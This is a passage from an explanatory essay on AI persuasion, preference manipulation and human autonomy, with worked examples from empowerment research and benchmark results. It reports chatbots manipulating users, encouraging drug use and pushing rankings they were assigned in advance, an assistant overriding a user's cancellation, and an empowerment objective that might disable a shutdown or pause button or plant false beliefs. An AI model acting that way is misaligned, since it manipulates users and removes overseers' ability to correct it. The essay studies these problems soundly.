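In another experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. When the same people faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. If the conversation had made people care more about helping children, they would probably have given more the second time too, so it doesn't seem to have caused much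 lasting change in what they wanted.

A single conversation is weak evidence of what years of conversations would do. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the experiments show what it can do when asked.

### Tailored advice

Persuasion can be harder to notice when the advice is personal. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three similarly attractive shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

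The researchers assigned the AI's ranking by rotation before the conversation, without regard to the participant. Personal facts can be a good reason to change a ranking, since someone close to retirement may want safer shares. But the AI could use the same person's age or income to argue for whichever ranking it had been given, so moving towards that ranking did not mean moving towards what suited them.

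Participants who got tailored arguments did not rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy, correct or likeable than the others did, so a company that tracked only its users' ratings would have missed the effect. Tailoring also didn't detectably change how likely participants said they were to invest in each share. Rankings can change even when these scores barely do, because a small shift can reverse the order of two close options. For example, someone who scores two shares at 61 and 60 out of 100 would reverse their order by lowering the first score by two points. The study comes closer than the others to measuring preferences because it recorded rankings, but a ranking of shares is mostly a judgement about how to make money. The study doesn't show that anyone came to want different things from life.

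### Removing the incentive

Williams and colleagues' chatbot manipulated its users without being instructed to, so a ban on instructions to persuade would not have stopped it. Several researchers have tried to change the objective instead.

Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender system for moving people away from a predicted baseline. They train a model on people's past choices to predict how their tastes would develop under a new system, and how they would develop under random recommendations, which stand in for having no system. The distance between the two is

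D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

where xₜ describes the item the person chooses at step *t* under the new system, uₜ is their predicted taste under that system, and sₜ is their predicted taste under the baseline. Each product gives the item's value to a person with those tastes. Suppose a reader's tastes for politics and sport would be 0.9 and 0.1 under the new system, and 0.5 and 0.5 under the baseline. A purely political article is worth 0.9 to the reader the system would produce and 0.5 to the reader it would replace, so it adds 0.4 to the distance. Ten such articles add 4.

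In the simulation, the system trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure than the one that considered only the next click, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. The penalised system still attracted engagement. A weakness of the formula is that it counts only changes that make people value the chosen items more. If the system left the reader bored with everything, with tastes of 0.2 and 0.2, the same article would contribute −0.3 and the distance would shrink. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could substitute another measure. They also accept that the penalty will apply to some harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete. The predictions also depend on an assumed link between choices and tastes, which may be wrong for any of the reasons that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour.

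Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to avoid rewarding a system for changing people, without having to specify which tastes are good. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. Like natural shifts reward, their objective scores each action as if anything delicate had developed as it would have under some default action, so the system gains no reward from effects it produces by changing something delicate.

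Suppose a reader clicks on 6 articles a day if they are balanced, or 5 if they are angry. A day of angry articles turns the reader into a partisan who clicks on 10 angry articles the next day. Over two days, balanced articles get 12 clicks and angry ones get 15, so an ordinary system shows angry articles. The new objective scores day two as if the reader had not changed, which limits that day to 6 clicks. Starting with angry articles then scores 11, compared with 12 for balanced articles on both days, so the system shows balanced articles.

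But if the unchanged reader clicked on 7 angry articles a day, the new objective would also favor angry articles, and the reader would still become a partisan. The objective removes the system's incentive to change people, but people can still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on delicate things being stable, meaning that they are rarely harmed unless something deliberately targets them. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be like this, but admit that nobody knows how to prove it for any system. Beyond a single step, experiments alone also cannot provide the information the objective requires, because no one can observe a reader who has read the angry articles and also remained unchanged, so designers must fill the gap with a causal model.

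Kanwal and Tran would allow influence on preferences but limit its size and speed. At each step, their rule measures the distance between a person's expected preferences and those expected under a baseline, which for an educational system might be a human tutor. Each distance must stay under a cap, and the sum of the distances must stay within a budget.

As written, the cap does not limit how fast someone changes. With a cap of 5 points, a system could move someone 5 points in an afternoon and comply, but it would break the rule by moving them 6 points over ten years. The budget also counts the same change again at every step. If the budget is 60 points and a student moves 3 points from the baseline and stays there, it runs out after 20 steps even though the student has not moved any further. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes more than brief ones, which may be sensible for a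 news feed, but a school needs the opposite. The rule also compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push someone 20 points to the left or 20 to the right, their expected position would not change and the system would comply. Designers could fix these flaws, for instance by limiting the change between one step and the next, but they would still have to decide how much change is too much.

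### Which influence is legitimate?

Limits on influence can also hinder AI systems used for therapy or tutoring. Someone in therapy for a fear of flying wants to change quickly, and an objective that ignored every effect that comes from changing a student's mind would not reward teaching. Designers could exclude only changes to political beliefs and still count changes to knowledge, but learning history changes people's politics. A rule against influence therefore has to specify which influence is legitimate. The main proposed criteria are consent, transparency and endorsement afterwards.

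**Consent** explains why the therapist may work on the client's fear of flying but not on their religion. Yang draws a similar line for assistants that remember their users. A user may authorise an assistant to hold them to a rule, but without that permission, the assistant should not override a current instruction based on what it has inferred about them. In one condition of an experiment by Yang, participants wanted to cancel something, but the assistant wrote a letter suspending it instead. Of those who received this letter, 75.0% sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

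Consent is less helpful when the person asks for something harmful. In Williams and colleagues' study, some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs, and the AI gave it to them. People also can't foresee everything they are agreeing to. Someone who asks for investment advice has not obviously agreed to have their age and income used in a sales pitch.

**Transparency** would require the system to tell people that it is influencing them, and how. This does little to protect them. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed that the AI was tailoring its arguments, and those who got arguments based on their lives reported being influenced more, yet they still moved towards the AI's ranking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

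Transparency can still test whether influence is legitimate, even if it does not stop the influence. A teacher can explain exactly how a lesson is meant to work and still teach it. The test is whether people would object if they knew the full story, and a label such as "personalised" leaves most of it out. Rahman and colleagues' participants knew about the tailoring. Most would have wanted to know that the AI had received its ranking in advance and was presenting it as its own judgement, but they did not find this out until the experiment was over.

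**Endorsement afterwards** fits education and therapy well, because students and clients often complain at the time and are grateful later. Kanwal and Tran formalize it by requiring that a person's dissatisfaction, judged by the preferences they end up with, stay below a set level. The result depends on when someone asks. A client may resent therapy after three weeks and value it after a year, while a user who welcomes encouragement to take drugs tonight may regret it by the weekend. The more serious problem is that the influence itself can produce the approval, as it does for Bob the conspiracy theorist.

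Kanwal and Tran therefore add the condition that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This would rule out converting Bob with false stories, however happy he is afterwards. It would also rule out persuading people with more claims than anyone has time to check, if enough of them are wrong. It would not rule out telling Bob only true things, chosen so that he draws the wrong conclusion.

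The tests work better in combination. An app that helps a smoker quit passes all of them if the smoker asked for the help, understands the app's methods and is glad a year later. A schoolchild usually has not consented, may not understand the methods, and can endorse the result only years later. Societies let teachers change children anyway, partly because parents, inspectors and a published curriculum keep some check on the teaching. An AI tutor could work under similar checks. It is less clear who would check a general chatbot that talks to people privately about money, politics and marriage.

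## Should people decide for themselves even when a machine would decide better?

Nadia has to choose a degree, and three assistants could help her. The first finds forty courses that would accept her and enrols her in the one it judges best, though she can switch to any of the others. The second lets her choose but shows her only three courses. The third shows her all forty and lets her choose, but it has praised whatever pays well in years of conversations with her.

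Each assistant damages a different thing that people call autonomy. The assistant that enrols Nadia gives her plenty of options but makes the decision for her. The one with the short list lets her decide but hides most of the options. The one that praises high pay leaves her the options and the decision, but the values she chooses by may not be her own. Even without machines, a person can have one of these things and lack the others. A monk who has taken a vow of obedience has few options and makes few decisions, yet he may have thought harder about his values than most people think about theirs.

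### Counting options

Having options looks like the easiest of these to measure. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank menus, meaning finite sets of options, by the freedom they offer. They considered three axioms:

- **No choice.** All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Growth.** A menu of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
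- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three of these reasonable-sounding axioms, and it simply counts the options. Suppose Nadia can get to lectures only by train, or only in a red car. The no-choice axiom implies that the two situations offer equal freedom. Adding a blue car to both preserves the tie, by independence, so a train and a blue car offer no more freedom than a red car and a blue car. Further swaps of this kind show that all menus of the same size tie, and the growth axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones. An assistant judged by this ranking could score well by showing Nadia forty versions of the same course.

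Amartya Sen replied that the freedom a menu offers depends on how people value its options. Three courses Nadia would hate give her less freedom than three she would love. He rejected the no-choice axiom for the same reason, arguing that being forced to do something dreadful reduces someone's freedom more than being forced to do what they would have chosen anyway.

But if only Nadia's present preferences count, a menu may be worth no more than her favourite course, and an assistant could delete the other thirty-nine without taking anything from her. Sen did not accept that either. He pointed out that someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but the one who fasts could have eaten. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed considering all the preferences that a reasonable person in Nadia's position might have. This would keep a philosophy course on the menu of a student who currently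 wants engineering, but somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

### Why leave the decision with the person?

Knowing exactly how good each option is would not settle who should choose among them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two practical reasons for leaving people to run their own lives. They usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and they develop judgement only by using it.

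Both reasons weaken as machines improve. An assistant that has read ten years of Nadia's messages may predict better than she can which course she will enjoy, and she may not need much judgement of her own if the assistant is always available. But Mill had a further reason, which was that it matters what people are like as well as what gets done. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a great loss to exchange people for them.

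Russell treats autonomy as one of the things people prefer. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that in the long run people do not want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities. A machine that serves their preferences will therefore sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. On this account, autonomy needs no separate principle, because it is already covered by Russell's first principle, that machines should serve human preferences.

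Others hold that decisions about Nadia's life belong to her, whether or not she enjoys making them or makes them well. Immanuel Kant objected to a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for young children, because such a government treats adults as unable to judge what is good for them. This is the usual objection to paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices against their will for their own good. Many liberals share it without accepting the rest of Kant's philosophy.

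Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life. Such a person needs the mental abilities to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only things like when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes decisions all day, but they give him little control over the course of his life. Raz holds that other people have a duty to help provide the conditions for autonomy as well as a duty not to interfere.

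Suppose Nadia now wants to hand over every decision, from lunch to marriage. Mill's practical reasons for letting people decide for themselves don't rule this out if the assistant knows her well and she doesn't need practice at making decisions. He would still object to an arrangement she could never end, since he argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery.

Russell's account depends on what Nadia really prefers. If she is lazy today but would hate to find herself helpless at fifty, the assistant should hold back. But if she has thought about it and still wants to hand everything over, satisfying her preferences means deciding everything for her. Russell's claim that people do not want this is a prediction about most people, and it could be false of Nadia. If the assistant refuses anyway to protect her autonomy, it overrules a choice that respect for her autonomy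 would seem to require it to accept.

If Nadia's decisions belong to her, she can arguably give them away, as she can give away her car. Kantians often deny this, arguing that people owe it to themselves to use their own reason. Kant mocked people who let a book understand for them and a doctor choose their diet. But a machine that forced Nadia to choose her own lunch would also treat her like a child. It seems best for the assistant to accept the tasks she gives it, let her take any of them back, and leave her the decisions that depend on what she cares about.

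Raz's theory of authority suggests when people should defer to a machine. He argues that people have reason to follow someone else's directions when they would act on their own reasons better by doing so than by relying on their own judgement. In later work he limits this to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Under this limit, Nadia has reason to follow the assistant's directions on her tax return but not on her marriage, even if the assistant is better at both.

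### A decision that costs ten dollars

Suppose a decision is worth $100 to Nadia if she gets it right and nothing if she gets it wrong. The assistant would be right 95% of the time and Nadia 85%. On average, the decision is worth $95 to her if she hands it over and $85 if she makes it herself, so making it herself costs her $10.

Nadia can sometimes recover the $10 for the reasons Mill gives. The two percentages are averages, so she may still know more than the assistant in particular cases. Suppose that in one such decision out of ten she has private knowledge and is always right, while the assistant is right only 60% of the time. If she makes that decision and hands over the other nine, the average rises to $99, more than either would get alone. To do this, she must be able to recognise the cases in which she knows better.

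The practice Nadia gets could also justify deciding for herself. If making this decision raises her accuracy from 85% to 86%, she gains an average of $1 each time she makes a similar decision alone, so she needs more than ten of them to make up for what she loses on this one. If she plans to hand over all her later decisions, the practice has no dollar value. The argument that people should decide in order to learn therefore assumes that they will keep making decisions themselves.

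In Russell's view, whether an assistant should let Nadia decide for herself depends on whether she would pay more than $10 to do so. The assistant should stand back if it knew she would pay $12, but not if it knew she would pay only $3. If the stakes were $1 million, deciding alone would cost her $100,000, and few people are likely to value deciding that much.

If the decision belongs to Nadia, the assistant should tell her that it is right more often and then do as she asks, whichever stake is involved. This differs from Russell's account when she refuses help and the assistant is confident that helping would leave her better off by her own standards. Few liberals forbid interference altogether. Mill would let a bystander seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because that person does not want to fall into the river. Nadia has heard the odds and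 still wants to choose, so Mill's exception does not cover her.

### What people pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure how much people would pay to decide for themselves. This is difficult because people may keep a decision because they expect to do better with it, not because they value deciding. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a two-part experiment to separate these motives.

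In the first, one participant, the principal, starts with the right to choose between two projects and can pass that right to another, the agent. Whoever ends up with the right also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success, and pays for that effort. The principal sets a minimum effort level, and the right passes to the agent only if the agent has chosen at least that much.

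In one of the games, a principal who keeps the right to decide does best with an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. After that cost, they have a 60% chance of earning 184 points and a 40% chance of earning 64, or 136 on average. If the agent decides, the principal gets 190 points if the agent's project succeeds and 100 if it fails. A principal who cared only about their own average earnings should therefore delegate if the agent's effort will be at least 40, because 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 is also 136. If a principal insists on at least 65, delegating at that minimum is worth 158.5 points, so they require about 17% more than they would earn by deciding themselves.

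Real participants may dislike risk or care about the agent's earnings. To account for this, the experiment's second part turns each principal's choices into two lotteries without telling them. One has the payoffs of keeping control, and the other has the payoffs of delegating at the minimum they had set. The principal states the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each lottery. If deciding had no value in itself, the two payments would be equal. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more.

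In a replication also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) found almost the same figure, 17.0%, among 60 principals in Cologne. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) found averages between 13% and 25% among 274 principals in France and Japan.

Ferreira and colleagues also replaced the agent with a computer program in some sessions. Principals then had no other person's will to escape and no one to exercise power over, but they still valued keeping control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. The researchers conclude that people wanted to carry out their own decisions. This suggests that people would still want control when the delegate is an AI, although the program in the experiment chose its effort at random, so principals were not turning down a capable assistant.

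*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports a simpler experiment using a quiz. Participants looked briefly at their own questions and a partner's, and estimated the chance that each of them would answer correctly. They then chose whether to stake $20 on their own answer or their partner's. Someone who gave themselves a 60% chance and their partner a 70% chance would earn $2 less on average by betting on themselves. If participants had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they actually did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings.

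Because the researchers used each participant's own estimates, overconfidence cannot explain the gap. Participants were paying to have the result depend on their own performance, which is slightly different from paying for the right to decide, since those who backed their partner had also made that decision themselves.

By these percentages, the extra $10 is close to the minimum Nadia would need to hand over the decision. It is about 12% of the $85 she can expect from deciding alone, which is within the range that Owens and colleagues found. At Bartling and colleagues' average of 16.7%, she would want about $99, and the assistant offers only $95.

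Individuals vary a lot around these averages. In a 2012 version of the quiz paper, Owens and colleagues report that the most common premium was zero, that just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and that some would pay to avoid control. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, 89% of principals valued delegation lotteries more than control lotteries. The two methods therefore give different estimates of how many people have the preference at all, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that their task was abstract and required a lot of reasoning from participants.

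Studies of delegation to AI find a similar wish for control, but few separate it from doubts about the machine. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with the help of AI. Those who preferred an adviser mostly wrote that they wanted to keep full control, while those who preferred a delegate wanted to save mental effort. The paper suggests that giving up authority may reduce people's sense of autonomy, but it did not measure this directly.

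*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they had more confidence in the AI's accuracy, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose Nadia first thinks the assistant is right 75% of the time, and its record supports 95%. If she moves halfway, she will rate it at 85%, the same as she rates herself, and see no reason to delegate. An observer might think she wants to decide for herself, when she has only underestimated the assistant.

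Many people seem to want a machine's help while keeping some control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants who were asked about tasks at home and at work often wanted an AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants could let an algorithm set prices for them. Between 45% and 86% did so, and significantly more delegated when they could override the algorithm.

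### What the price leaves out

A little control may be enough to satisfy people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the result. A company could exploit this with an override button that does nothing. If users never found out, they might delegate happily and report that they felt in control. Russell could object that people want actual control, not just the feeling of it, but an experiment that measures willingness to delegate would not distinguish the two.

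The price someone puts on a decision also doesn't determine whether others may make it for them without asking. Someone might be willing to sell their vote for $20, but this does not entitle anyone to take it and leave $20 in its place. If Nadia values a decision at $3, an assistant that takes it from her without asking and earns her $10 has made her $7 better off and may still have wronged her. Those who think the decision belongs to her will say that the experiments measured how much people like deciding, and that they respect her right to decide for a different reason.

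The amounts a person would accept for giving up individual decisions may not add up to what she would want for giving up all of them. Nadia might reasonably accept $10 to let an assistant make any one of a thousand decisions, because the other 999 would still give her practice and a sense of running her own affairs. If she hands over all thousand at $10 each, she will have $10,000 but may find she wanted far more for the whole set. An assistant would never learn this by asking her about one decision at a time.

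How much people will pay to decide for themselves also depends on their situation. Buffat and colleagues repeated their experiment with teams of two and found an average of 17.6%, similar to the average for individuals. But it was 8.6% in teams that worked together smoothly and 38.7% in teams where somebody felt excluded or gave up. This comparison was exploratory and included only nine teams of the second kind. Someone who has spent their life obeying others may be willing to pay little to decide because they have adapted to obeying. If we measured the value of autonomy by what people will pay for it, we would conclude that the people with the least control have the weakest claim to more.

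Owens and colleagues also ask whether paying for control counts as a loss. If Nadia gives up $10 because she wrongly thinks she is the better judge, she has made a mistake and the assistant should tell her so. If she knows the odds and pays anyway, she may have bought something she wanted.

### Machines that help too much

The experiments concern decisions that take minutes, but Russell is more worried about what happens over generations. In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people live alone in underground rooms where a machine supplies everything they need, and they pass the time giving and hearing lectures. Because nobody understands the whole machine anymore, nobody can repair it when it breaks down, and the people die.

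Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and thinks they did so largely because society would have collapsed otherwise. We also reward competence with grades and prizes, but he suspects that these customs exist mostly because competence has been useful. If machines make it useless, the customs may decay quickly. He ranks a future in which most people have lost their purpose alongside nuclear war and climate change as a disaster.

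Short-sighted choices could lead to the outcome Russell fears. Suppose an upgrade to an assistant gives its owner a benefit of 10 units this year, but the owner's lost skill takes away 2 units a year for the next 20 years. The owner loses 30 units overall. Someone who looks only two years ahead counts a loss of just 4, so they buy the upgrade, then buy another on the same terms the following year. A company whose assistant limited its help to preserve its owner's skills would lose these customers to a company whose assistant did not.

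This is a problem for Russell's own proposal as well as for the market. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour would observe people choosing more help every time. To infer that they do not really want it, the machine would have to assume that their choices are short-sighted, which behaviour alone cannot show.

There is also a good case for delegating much more than people do now. If Nadia spends a quarter of an hour on each of 20 small decisions a week, about insurance, deliveries and appointments, handing them over would give her five more hours a week for things she values, such as music or her friends. People who could afford servants or accountants have delegated such decisions for centuries, and few of them thought it made their lives less their own. Most people also do not regret forgetting how to do long division now that calculators can do it for them.

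People do not always give up a skill when a machine surpasses them. Chess remained popular after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, which is evidence against the fear that people learn only because they must. But chess is fun, and a society also depends on skills that hardly anyone would practise for pleasure, such as auditing accounts or inspecting bridges. If nobody learns these skills, people will have no way to tell whether machines are doing the work well.

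The case for delegation is strongest for adults who already know what they want to do with the time it frees. Nadia can hand over her insurance because she has handled it herself and knows what she is giving up. A child who has never had to choose anything lacks that experience, and 80,000 Hours, summarizing Russell's view, asks how such children would learn enough to work out what they want machines to do for them.

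## Can a machine be built to preserve human autonomy, and how would we know?

An AI assistant might protect a person's control over their life without working out what they want from it. It would need a measure of how much difference the person's actions make, and a training objective that rewards keeping that measure high. Computer scientists have such a measure, called empowerment, and have begun to train assistants on it. Other researchers have examined whether existing chatbots leave their users in control.

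### Control, measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005, borrowing it from the theory of communication. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions, A, and the states that result, S:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state, in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they usually do.

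Suppose Nadia is in a lift with eight buttons, each of which reliably takes her to a different floor. If she presses each button equally often, an observer who can't see which one she pressed has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about where she will go. Seeing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If the lift served only four floors, her empowerment would be 2 bits. If the lift ignored the buttons and picked a floor at random, she could still end up on any of the eight, but her empowerment would be zero.

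This improves on counting options, because two buttons for the same floor add nothing. But the formula treats every difference between states alike. Choosing a six-digit PIN gives Nadia about 20 bits, while choosing whether to have an operation gives her one. Designers can leave PINs out of the description of a state, but then they are deciding which choices matter to her.

### Clearing the way

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to train assistants that do not know the goals of the people they help. They imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person where it thinks they are going, or it could move the objects and let them walk. Moving the objects helps no matter where the person is going.

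They tested this in a simulation where heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid and an assistant could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials that began with four blocks around the person.

| What the assistant does | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
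| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant, mistaken or unsure about the goal, put a block on top of it. The simulated person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Raising empowerment avoided this problem but took longer. Du and colleagues also tested a rougher measure of empowerment with people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players succeeded more often.

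Calculating empowerment becomes very hard when there are many possible states. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with "effective" empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the most informative behaviour possible. A neural network can estimate this from recorded play. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen, with a program imitating a human cook. In the most cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred rewards, and 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' method. The lead over the random assistant was smaller in the other two kitchens.

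In one game, a pot was nearly full, but the simulated cook had just put an onion in an empty one. The assistant added its onion to the cook's pot instead of the nearly full one because that gave the cook's action more effect.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward, averaged over every reward function the person might have, with all of them equally likely. Real people's aims are much less varied, so the theorem is weak evidence of how well the assistant would serve the aims people commonly have.

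### Stopping before the decision

A person writing a program or a letter could continue it in countless ways, so nobody can list all the states that could result. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses predictability instead of trying to list them. If anyone could guess the next few words, writing them gives a person little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write those words and stop where guessing becomes hard, because the person probably has a decision to make there.

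To train the assistant, researchers cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the rest is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, without anyone having to rate its suggestions. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, each given the words before it. The running product is 0.99, then 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

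When language models played the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on ordinary continuations. Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people, who worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The baseline in this study was the same language model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

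| | Trained to empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 said they would rather use the assistant trained to empower, although they accepted fewer of its suggestions (about 17 each, compared with about 21 of the baseline's). They may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less often. The study was small, used competition puzzles as tasks, and did not measure how much control participants had over the finished program. The programs used for training were also written by a language model.

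Predictability is an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough because it sets only an upper limit on a person's influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. A bigger problem for autonomy is that an important choice can be easy to predict. If 95% of patients tick the same box on a consent form, an assistant trained in this way would learn to tick it, even for the 5% who would have refused.

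### When more options mean less control

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals they could reach:

power = log₂ (V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + …)

Each V is the person's chance of achieving one possible goal if they tried. If Nadia can reliably reach any of eight goals, her power is 3 bits, as in the lift example. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, a goal she has a 50% chance of reaching counts a quarter as much as one she is certain to reach.

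Because the formula uses chances of success, it can account for the mistakes people make when they have too many options. Suppose Nadia wants one particular course, which is worth 1 to her, and the others are worth 0. She chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 3, and ζ is 2.

| Courses offered | Chance of choosing the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 74% | 2.1 |
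| 19 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.2 |

Nadia has the most power when she chooses from nineteen courses. An assistant that maximised this measure would cut the list of forty courses to nineteen, whereas one that maximised ordinary empowerment would show her all forty. But even with nineteen, she picks the wrong course almost half the time. If ζ were 3, about ten courses would give her the most power. The designers choose ζ, so they, rather than Nadia, decide how many extra mistakes the added variety is worth.

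Some options add to a person's measured power without being useful to them. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can go on holiday to fewer places, and that an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason. Any long commitment, such as a marriage or a medical degree, also lowers measured power.

Effective empowerment, which is based only on what people actually do, does not solve this. If Nadia takes the 8:15 train every morning, an observer learns nothing new from her choice of train, so it adds nothing to her effective empowerment even if she could take any of eight trains. An assistant could raise the figure by making her less sure which train to take. Neither version of the measure accounts for the fact that someone who has made up her mind has not lost control of her life.

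### One person's power against another's

Suppose Ann and Bob share an office, and Ann's assistant can install a lock that only she controls. An assistant that empowers only Ann will install it because it gives her the power to keep Bob out, even though he loses the power to come in. Myers and colleagues warn that designers must consider whose empowerment to increase, and that reversing one sign in their method would produce a machine that makes a chosen person, such as a political opponent, as powerless as possible.

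Heitzig and Potham's machine serves everyone it affects. At any one time, it tries to keep the sum of 1/X as small as possible, where X is each person's effective number of reachable goals. Suppose Ann and Bob can each reach two goals, for a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the machine takes away one of Ann's goals, her term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however many goals Bob gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to stop a machine from taking someone's last choice to empower another person.

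The protection fails when several people gain. If Cara can also reach two goals, the sum starts at 1.5. Reducing Ann to one goal while giving Bob and Cara ten each lowers it to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the machine would do it. A larger exponent on X would protect Ann when more people stand to gain, but any fixed exponent fails to protect her once enough people benefit.

Heitzig and Potham list other unwelcome behaviour that their objective could produce. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would lose its help for good, and it might disable even a pause button if it estimated that it was empowering people a great deal. In the off-switch game, the machine's uncertainty about people's preferences is meant to prevent this. A machine that tries to empower people doesn't need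 to know their preferences, but it can still overestimate its own usefulness.

The objective has so far been tested only on a small grid, with a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and got out of the way, although it was never told where the person wanted to go. Because the test included only one person, the robot did not have to choose whom to empower.

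### Scoring chatbots

Researchers can check whether the replies of today's chatbots support empowerment, even though developers did not train them to maximise it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 requests for each behaviour. One language model wrote the requests, and another marked the replies by deducting points from ten.

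| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even at a cost in money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim that the user slipped into a long paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major decision with a user who has asked the model to make it | 39% |
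| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, compared with 56% for Meta's. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Newer models were not always better. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

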